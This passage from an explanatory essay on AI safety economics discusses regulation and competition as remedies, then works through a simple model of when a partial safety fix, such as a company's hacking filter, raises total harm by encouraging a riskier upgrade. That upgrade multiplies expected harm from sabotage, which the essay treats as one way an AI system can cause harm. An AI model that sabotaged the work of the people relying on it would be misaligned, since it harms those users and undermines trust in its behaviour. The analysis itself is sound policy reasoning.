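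One remedy, recommended in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is to improve the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. Another is to set rules that bind everyone, but they have to cover the right companies. In the economic model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak standard that applies only to firms adapting an AI for particular uses can backfire, while suitable standards for both those firms and the AI's original developer improve safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition can also favor safety, since legal liability and the advantages of a reliable product can reward careful companies.

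### When a fix lowers net safety

A fix makes things less safe overall only if it changes what somebody does and that change adds more harm than the fix removes. If the fix covers a fraction c of the harm and the new behaviour multiplies the original harm by k, the remaining harm is (1 − c) × k times the original. The fix therefore increases total harm if k is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − c).

The example company's hacking filter has 36% coverage, so an increase of just over 56% in the underlying harm would cancel its benefit. For a fix with 90% coverage, the harm would have to grow tenfold. The benefit of a low-coverage fix is therefore easier to cancel, especially if people mistake the fix's efficacy for its coverage and feel safer than they are.

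The extra harm is also likely to come through pathways that the fix doesn't address. Suppose customers were worried about hacking, so the company had put off the upgrade that raises expected harm from sabotage from 30 units to 330. The filter passes its tests, the customers are satisfied, and the company goes ahead with the upgrade. Total expected harm rises from 100 units to 364, even though the filter works as well as the tests showed.

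The company can keep the benefit of the filter if it decides about the upgrade separately. If its rule were to deploy only when total expected harm stays below 100 units, it would install the filter and still refuse the upgrade. But that decision depends on the 330 units for sabotage, which is the number the company knows least about.
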